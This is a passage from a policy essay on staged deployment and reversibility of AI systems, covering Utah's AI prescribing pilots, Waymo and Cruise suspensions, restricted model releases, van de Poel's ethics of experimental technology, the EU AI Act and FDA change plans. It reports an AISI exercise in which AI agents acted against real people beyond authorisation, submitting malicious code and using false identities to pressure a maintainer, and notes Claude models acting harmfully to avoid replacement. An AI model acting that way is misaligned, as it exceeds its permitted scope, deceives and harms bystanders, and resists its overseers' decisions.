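In Utah, an authority outside the company controls the steps. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for one company's product for up to a year, with at most two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using an app there that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors' review has three stages. This table combines the patient numbers in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)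 with the review rules in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors check every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Doctors check every prescription afterwards, once a week |
| After the first 500 | Doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

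After 100 patients, the app can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it has not missed a single "hard stop", a case it has to refuse or pass to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient. The state must also approve each move. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company has to report it within 24 hours and doctors go back to reviewing everything. So Utah decided in advance what would return the app to an earlier stage, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2.

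The first 500 patients are too few to reliably find rare mistakes. If the app treated one patient in 1,000 whom it should have refused, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake would be 9.5% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. After that, doctors would see only about a tenth of the cases. However, Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and a wrong acne cream usually causes nothing worse than redness or peeling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test uses where mistakes do more harm or are harder to undo. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the office raises the required agreement from 98% for the first 250 requests to 99% for the next 1,000, when doctors no longer check prescriptions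 before they go out.

An older pilot shows that Utah doesn't move a system to the next stage just because time has passed. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, from a list that began with 191 drugs. Its agreement started in October 2025, and a year later a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state had meanwhile made the first stage harder to leave by requiring 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total. It also removed two drugs from the list, which is a partial reversal.

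The evidence may not be the only reason for this slow progress. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state refused but set up a joint working group with the board. A doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews in the Nolla pilot.

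It also matters who measures the results. In Doctronic's first five months, its own doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The company also reports 97%, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. Counting this way could make it easier for a pilot to meet a required level of agreement. The state has begun an independent review.

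Some patients may already be starting to rely on the service. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that repeat use is "off the charts", though he has an interest in saying so. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state or the company can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. A patient who had just received a 90-day renewal would then have up to three months to find a doctor. The monthly reports must cover renewals, refusals, agreement with doctors and complaints, but not how patients would manage without the service. After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had learned of no serious safety incident and had planned most measurements of benefit for later stages.

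### Robotaxis on freeways and in floods

Robotaxi companies have reversed larger stages of deployment. In August 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise lost a great deal of money, but probably few residents had come to depend on round-the-clock rides in about ten weeks.

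Waymo is now much bigger than Cruise ever was. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week across 15 markets in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that the company has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by then. Before Waymo carries paying passengers in a new area, its drivers map the streets and its specialists test the cars, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

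In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in Texas detected water on a fast road, slowed down and drove in. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on the same day, and then recalled 3,791 of them to change their software. Despite these measures, another car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta in May, and Waymo suspended its service there and throughout Texas. It had opened in Dallas only three months earlier, according to Fox 4 News' *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. Waymo has since resumed service in the Texas cities.

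That same month Waymo also took its cars off freeways. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that a rider had posted a video of one speeding through a closed construction zone with police behind it. Waymo said it was improving the software and expected to return soon. By autumn it was offering freeway trips again in the four areas where it had stopped them, and also in Austin.

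On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an immediate danger to the public because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports these events and says Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) confirms that the company stopped its commercial freeway rides in every market. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes.

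Waymo reversed the freeway stage twice for much the same fault. Ending freeway rides took only days each time, but whatever checks Waymo ran before reopening did not reveal that the fault remained. The fault may be too rare for a modest test to catch. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, though presumably mostly on city streets. A cautious plan would require more evidence before a second opening than before the first, because the first opening showed that the earlier tests were inadequate.

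Commercial pressure works against that. Waymo wanted to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, and *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes access to freeways and airports as important for the company's expansion. In late October, about two weeks before the second suspension, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Even so, the first suspension did the company little lasting damage. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, a monthly record.

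### Restricted releases and a 14-day wait

Several AI developers limited access to their strongest models in 2026, but a limit on access is not always a step toward general release. Anthropic offers Mythos, the less restricted version of its strongest model, only to organisations it approves. Since November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2. Access depends on who the applicant is and what the work is for. No test result would open Mythos to everyone, and the arrangement can last indefinitely.

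Limiting access to the version with fewer safeguards still reduces how many people come to rely on it. But it also selects for users with difficult, specialised work, who may build more around the model than most people. Access to Mythos 5 ended for a time under a US government order of June 2026. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic has since added an internal delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced as an experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. The delay applies to an early and unusually important group of users, the researchers who would use the new model to build its successor. If they discovered a fault only after months of such work, it might already have affected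 the next model.

Fourteen days is long enough to run tests like the ones OpenAI developed for its long-running model. But the wait counts as a stage of deployment only if Anthropic looks for faults during that time and would extend the wait if it found one. The policy is less than a week old, so there has been nothing to reverse.

### Faults that a small stage can find

The case for staged deployment is strongest for rare faults in large services. If a service with five billion conversations a week started with only 1% of its traffic, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would still appear about 50 times in the first week.

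Someone also has to recognise the fault. If users report one case in a hundred, the developer has about a 39% chance of receiving a report in the first week and needs about six weeks for a 95% chance. Few of the early users will have rearranged their work by then. But if users report only one case in a thousand, a 95% chance takes more than a year, and many of the early users may have come to depend on the system by then. Better monitoring would shorten the wait with less harm than a larger first stage, which would expose more people to the fault.

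Even a well-run staged deployment exposes some people to risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection is weaker when the first users have agreed to take part and bear most of the risk themselves, as OpenAI's staff and Nolla's patients largely do. It is stronger in the case of the people repairing a freeway, who had not agreed to take part.

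Developers or governments at least partly reversed most of these deployments. In nearly every case, users had something easy to fall back on.

| Deployment | Was a stage reversed? | What users could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | Nothing needed, since they kept their copies |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Yes, by OpenAI | Its other models |
| Doctronic | Partly, when Utah removed two drugs | Their usual doctors |
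| Nolla Health | None reported in the first month | Doctors |
| Cruise | Yes, by California and then Cruise | Taxis, buses and Waymo |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes, by Waymo in May and after California's ban in November | The same cars on slower roads |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, by US government order | Older Claude models |

These cases are good evidence that people can reverse a stage while users depend little on the system, but they give little reason to think that staging keeps dependence low. Most of them lasted only months, and some of the systems might have created little dependence even if they had been released to everyone at once. The Pentagon's seven months without an easy replacement for Claude are a better guide to reversing a stage after users have built on the system.

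### Where stages fail

Results from an early stage can mislead if the first users or conditions are unusual. Waymo had long experience in Phoenix and San Francisco before flash floods stopped its cars in Texas and Georgia. Good results in a dry city show very little about floods, however many miles the cars drive there. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers are much better than most customers at noticing when a model misbehaves. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing some early users at random, or by treating each new kind of user or place as a new first stage, with close supervision.

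Other harms appear only at scale or over time, so a small stage can miss them even if its users are typical. Nolla's app can prescribe the antibiotic clindamycin for acne, and heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria. Suppose an app that costs $5 a month led many more people to use clindamycin. Doctors might have written the same prescriptions, so their agreement with the app would stay above 95% while resistance slowly grew in the population. Data from the first 500 patients could not reveal this, so the state would have to track prescriptions and resistance across Utah for years.

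Competition can turn the remaining steps of a staged deployment into a formality. By the last step of GPT-2's release, larger models were already public, so withholding it would have put OpenAI at some disadvantage and protected almost nobody. A company whose rival is ahead has a similar reason to treat an unclear result as a pass. An outside authority like the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can better resist this pressure, but it also has a reason to want a pilot to succeed, since fostering innovation is one of its three official aims. The office publishes the conditions in its agreements, so outsiders can at least see if it relaxes one.

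The first users may also become the most entrenched, as the Pentagon did with Claude. A developer could require early customers to keep their old procedure running as a condition of access. That would cost the customers money and remove some of the benefit, so the developer might have to charge them less.

### Testing for dependence

Dependence is the hardest fault to test for in stages, because nobody can measure it until it has formed. Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether a year with an AI assistant would leave its staff unable to check accounts by hand. It has to let some of them use the assistant for a year. Starting with 200 people instead of 20,000 limits the damage, but those 200 may still lose the skill.

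The firm could learn more from the test by planning interruptions. After six months, and again after twelve, it could take the assistant away from a randomly chosen half of the 200 for two weeks. It could then compare their speed and mistakes with their own results from before the trial and with those of colleagues who still have the assistant. The differences would roughly measure how much losing the assistant would harm performance, and a rise between the two interruptions would show that dependence was growing. The firm would need to decide beforehand how large a loss in performance should stop it from giving the assistant to everyone else.

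The model would probably be out of date before the year ended, but the result would still be useful for deciding about the next model, because people who stop checking accounts by hand lose practice whichever model does the work. Planning the interruption also weakens the test, since people who know the assistant will return in two weeks may put off difficult work until then. They would have little reason to relearn an old method, so the test would not show how quickly they could recover the skill if they had to.

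A small trial can also understate dependence, because the 200 accountants in it can ask thousands of colleagues who still do the work by hand. That help would gradually disappear if the whole firm used the assistant. The trial would be more realistic if every accountant in a few offices got the assistant, rather than individuals scattered across the firm. Even then, a struggling office could borrow staff from another or hire people who trained elsewhere, which would be much harder if every firm had adopted the assistant.

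## Rules and duties that keep revision possible

If an accounting firm gives 200 people an AI assistant for a year to find out whether they lose a skill, it is running an experiment on them. A developer that releases a model partly to learn what is wrong with it is doing much the same to its users. Medical researchers have long had rules about when they may experiment on people. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapted those rules to new technology in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015).

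### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. A technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years, but nobody has experience of storing its waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, people know a good deal about chat assistants' wrong answers but very little about how ten years of use affects a profession.

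He compared three codes on research with human subjects and arrived at sixteen conditions. Six of them bear most directly on entrenchment:

- There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits, so laboratory and field tests come first.
- Those responsible are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- They scale it up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
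- They keep it flexible and avoid lock-in.
- The subjects know about the experiment.
- The subjects can withdraw from it.

The other conditions include monitoring, protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm. Van de Poel treats the sixteen conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist.

In his scheme, avoiding lock-in is part of the duty not to harm people. If nobody yet knows what harm a product does, making it hard to leave takes away one of the main protections against that harm. Companies more often treat lock-in as a commercial matter, and a developer may be pleased that its customers find it hard to leave.

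Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body rather than consent from every affected person. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected, and requiring each person's consent would let one person veto something that benefits millions. The information people would need to decide may not exist either, because some of the risks are unknown. He adds the right to withdraw and other protections so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a few people. Most AI products fail the approval condition. OpenAI, for example, needed no public body's approval to put GPT-4o in front of hundreds of millions of people.

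The condition about other ways to learn is also stricter than it looks. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before it updated GPT-4o, so by this standard it had no good excuse for finding the fault through its users. The case for an experiment is much stronger when the concern is a slow loss of skill, because a year of real work may be the only way to learn about it.

*Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, summarises an argument by Kroes against the whole idea: "control" loses its usual scientific meaning when the thing under study is a technology together with the society that uses it (*Editors' Overview*). I think this is more a reason to introduce systems in stages than to drop the comparison with medicine.

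If a developer releases a system to everyone at once, there is nobody left to compare its users with, and the developer may learn very little.

### How entrenchment weakens the right to withdraw

*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels, points out that calling something an experiment suggests that people can stop it, adjust it or withdraw from it. A patient who leaves a clinical trial can normally go back to the usual treatment because the hospital still offers it and its doctors still know how to give it.

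Once an AI tool is entrenched, people can keep the right to refuse it but lose a good alternative. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found growths less often after the AI tool arrived. If the tool caused that fall, refusing it became more dangerous, because patients who refused would have had a worse examination than before the hospital introduced it.

Other people can withdraw only by giving up something much larger. An applicant who objects to a hiring model may have to give up on the job, and if every large employer uses a similar model, applying elsewhere won't help. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to employees, who may be able to avoid a tool only by resigning. A right to withdraw is therefore of little use unless someone pays to keep an alternative running.

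Some subjects instead want the experiment to continue after the developer has decided to end it, as the GPT-4o protests showed. Medical ethics has a partial answer. Van de Poel notes that the Helsinki Declaration, a code for medical research, includes giving participants access to a treatment after the trial. That supports giving people more time with a model that has served them well, but hardly with one that has turned out to be harmful.

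### A test that reached a stranger

Testing before release can also involve people who have not agreed to take part. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In ten runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

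AISI showed that it was willing to stop, ending every run within about an hour of a security alert. But the activity that triggered the alert had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the exercise itself. Being able to stop an experiment quickly is much less useful if nobody notices that it has gone wrong.

AISI did worse on whether it could have learned the same things in other ways. It had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, though it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It could probably have measured the models' skills without letting them reach strangers. A mock-up of the software site might even have revealed the same behaviour, although AISI would have had to guess that the mock-up was worth building.

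The maintainer had not agreed to the test and did not know about it. Rejecting the code did not let the maintainer leave the test, and the agent considered continuing under a new identity after someone publicly challenged it. AISI later told the people affected and helped remove what the agent had left behind, which was appropriate but could not make up for the lack of consent.

AISI's explanation of why it allowed open internet access is the most useful part of the report. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and this testing procedure became entrenched because AISI did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

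### Supervised testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers testing in real-world conditions, although it exempts most other research and testing before a system reaches the market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The rules for real-world testing matter most for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit.

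One route is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it still has to pay for damage it does to others.

Article 60 of the Act lets companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company needs an approved plan, and the test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Subjects normally have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company also needs a procedure for recalling the system promptly if the test has to end. Police can run tests without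 consent where asking for it would defeat the test's purpose, provided the test does not harm the subjects.

These rules come close to van de Poel's conditions. The time limit is a sensible guard against dependence, but it also means that testers can learn little about the effects of several years of use. Oddly, most of the protection ends when the product goes on sale. An applicant in a six-month trial of a hiring tool can refuse to take part and can have the result disregarded. Once the tool is on the market, the applicant is entitled to information and, in many cases, an explanation, but not to a decision made without the tool. The justification is that the tool has met the Act's requirements by then, but this applies only to faults that someone could have found by that point.

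### Systems already on the market

Many older systems will not have to meet those requirements at all. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, with effect from 27 July, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date the Bulgarian legal site NetLaw also gives. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

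Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, as the amendment clarified, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to extend this exemption to other units of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Agent Liability EU (2026), a website on AI law, reports that the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called this "a loophole".

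The exemption gives suppliers a reason to release early, and then a reason not to improve what they have released. Suppose that a redesign costs $R$, that complying with the Act costs $C$, and that a fault costs the supplier $f$ a month for the $T$ months it expects to go on selling the tool. A supplier that already complies will fix the fault if

$$fT > R$$

An exempt supplier has to count the cost of complying as well, if the redesign is large enough to end the exemption:

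$$fT > R + C$$

As an invented example, if the redesign costs €100,000, compliance costs €400,000 and sales last 20 months, the first supplier will fix any fault that costs it more than €5,000 a month, while the exempt supplier will fix only faults that cost it more than €25,000 a month.

American air pollution law offers a precedent. From the 1970s, it held new industrial plants to strict standards but exempted existing ones until their owners made major modifications. In a 2004 study of plants in New York State, the economists John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found that the rule made owners less likely to modify existing plants. They found little sign that it made owners close dirty plants sooner.

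An exemption for existing AI systems may not last as long in practice as one for old factories, because software goes out of date much faster. A hiring tool that nobody has significantly changed since 2027 may be impossible to sell by 2030, and large customers may require compliance even from exempt systems. Small repairs don't end the exemption, and other laws, including those against discrimination, apply throughout. There is also a fair argument for exempting existing systems, since a sudden duty to comply could force hospitals and employers to switch off tools they depend on.

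A fixed end date would answer that argument while discouraging revision less. If every old system had to comply by, say, 2030, a supplier would have to pay $C$ eventually, and redesigning the tool earlier would only bring the payment forward. The Act as adopted in 2024 already required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030, whether or not they had changed.

### Changes approved in advance

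The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tackled the cost of revision more directly. It regulates medical devices, including software that helps doctors to diagnose patients, and a maker normally needs fresh permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get that permission before it makes the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how this works:

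1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on more patients' data. It states how often it will make them, whether they will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. This covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, and the scores that the new version has to reach.
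3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will limit the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and authorises both.
5. When the maker later carries out a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without applying again. If the version fails and the maker cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not make the change.

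A change that isn't in the plan will usually need a new application. The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. Its maker has permission to retrain it to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the maker cannot advertise that ability without going back to the FDA.

Fixing the pass mark beforehand is valuable because a maker that has spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away a poor score. The FDA also wants each new version tested against both the original and the most recent one. Without the comparison with the original, a series of small losses could add up to a large one unnoticed. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether the maker has a plan for restoring an earlier version and whether users can decline an update, but it doesn't insist on either.

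Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, developed under an authorised plan, that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

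They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83 and the old one 34. Among the other 217 patients, the new version was right about 191 and the old one about 188. These gains are too small to be statistically significant, but the plan only required the new version to meet the original targets and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, with a margin for chance. The new version passed easily.

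The test shows that the update probably broke nothing. It cannot show how doctors will respond to the new version, and today's patients may differ from those in the test, whose cases researchers collected between 2005 and 2018. Other developers could copy the way the system handles missing data. Twenty-nine of the patients had no lung capacity measurement, and for them the system fell back on the first version. Hospitals therefore don't have to depend on an extra measurement, and the old version stays in working order.

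Few makers use these plans, which are optional. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers could not say why. One possible reason is that a maker has to know quite precisely what it will want to change. The plans suit a model that needs regular retraining as patients change, but they will seldom cover an unexpected fault.

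The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part plan of changes, methods and impact. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. An exempt older system may never have had a first assessment, in which case its provider could not use this provision.

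Language models are a harder case because a medical device maker may build on another company's model and have no control over that model's updates. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices and invited comments until 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates to the underlying model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards.

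That exchange would be risky unless the FDA also required a way for hospitals to stop using the device. Monitoring finds faults after hospitals have begun to rely on a device, when it is harder to remove. Formal rules may be years away. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, so the agency can still set terms before hospitals depend on such devices, at least for those that need its permission.

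### What developers and customers can do themselves

Developers and customers can act without waiting for a regulator. Most of the tools available to them are cheap compared with an emergency replacement, though there is little evidence that these tools work.

| Tool | What it makes easier | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal | Moving work fitted to one model | The developer, and anyone the old model harms meanwhile | Mixed, from GPT-4o |
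| Preserved weights | Reversing a withdrawal | The developer | Good for recent versions, none for old ones |
| A second supplier | Replacing the model and getting approval | The customer | A few cases, mostly companies' own accounts |
| Rehearsed exits | Finding hidden connections and keeping skills | The customer | Very little for AI |
| Expiring approvals | Ending use that nobody has re-examined | The applicant and the authority | Indirect |

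The withdrawals of GPT-4o suggest that notice helps people who need time to move their work but does little for those who are attached to the model. Notice is also unsuitable when a model has a dangerous fault. A developer could promise long notice when it retires a model for commercial reasons and reserve the right to withdraw a dangerous one immediately. Customers would then know in advance when they could lose a model without notice.

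In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers storage and not continued access, so it would not have satisfied the people who wanted GPT-4o back. But it means a withdrawn model could be brought back, which should make it easier to decide on a withdrawal when the case for it is uncertain. Anthropic also made the promise for safety reasons. In some of its tests, Claude models facing replacement had acted harmfully to avoid it, and the company hoped that preserving models would reduce their motive to do so, though it is unknown whether it does.

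A second supplier helps most if the customer already uses it for real work. The Defense Department's agreements with other AI companies were of little immediate use on its classified networks, because staff there could use only Claude. However, a second supplier doesn't restore lost skills. An insurance office that can switch between two models may still have nobody who can handle a claim without AI.

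That office needs to rehearse working without AI. It could switch the model off for two days every six months, see which other software stops working, and have its staff handle claims by hand. Work would be slower on those days, and some customers would wait longer. European banks already have a similar duty. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have exit plans for the outside technology services that support their critical functions, and to test those plans sufficiently. A test on paper would not show whether anyone still knew how to do the work.

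When an approval expires, someone must justify the system again to keep it in use, whereas an ordinary approval stands until someone challenges it. An expiry date on open internet access would have made AISI reconsider that practice before it tested much stronger models. Utah suspends its rules for up to a year at a time. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years, but suppliers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess themselves and need no certificate.

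Renewal can easily become a formality once people depend on the system. Suppose a state lets clinics use an AI prescriber for a year, and by the end of the year the clinics have laid off some of their doctors. Refusing to renew would leave patients without prescriptions, so the state will probably renew even if it has doubts. Independent regulators like those Callander recommends might resist political pressure to renew, but the clinics would still be short of doctors.

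The state could deal with this by requiring each clinic, as a condition of renewal, to show that it had recently worked for a week without the system and to report how long its patients had waited. The state would then know how a refusal would affect waiting times before it had to decide, and the clinics would have a reason to keep enough doctors. Paying those doctors would use up part of the saving that made the AI prescriber attractive.
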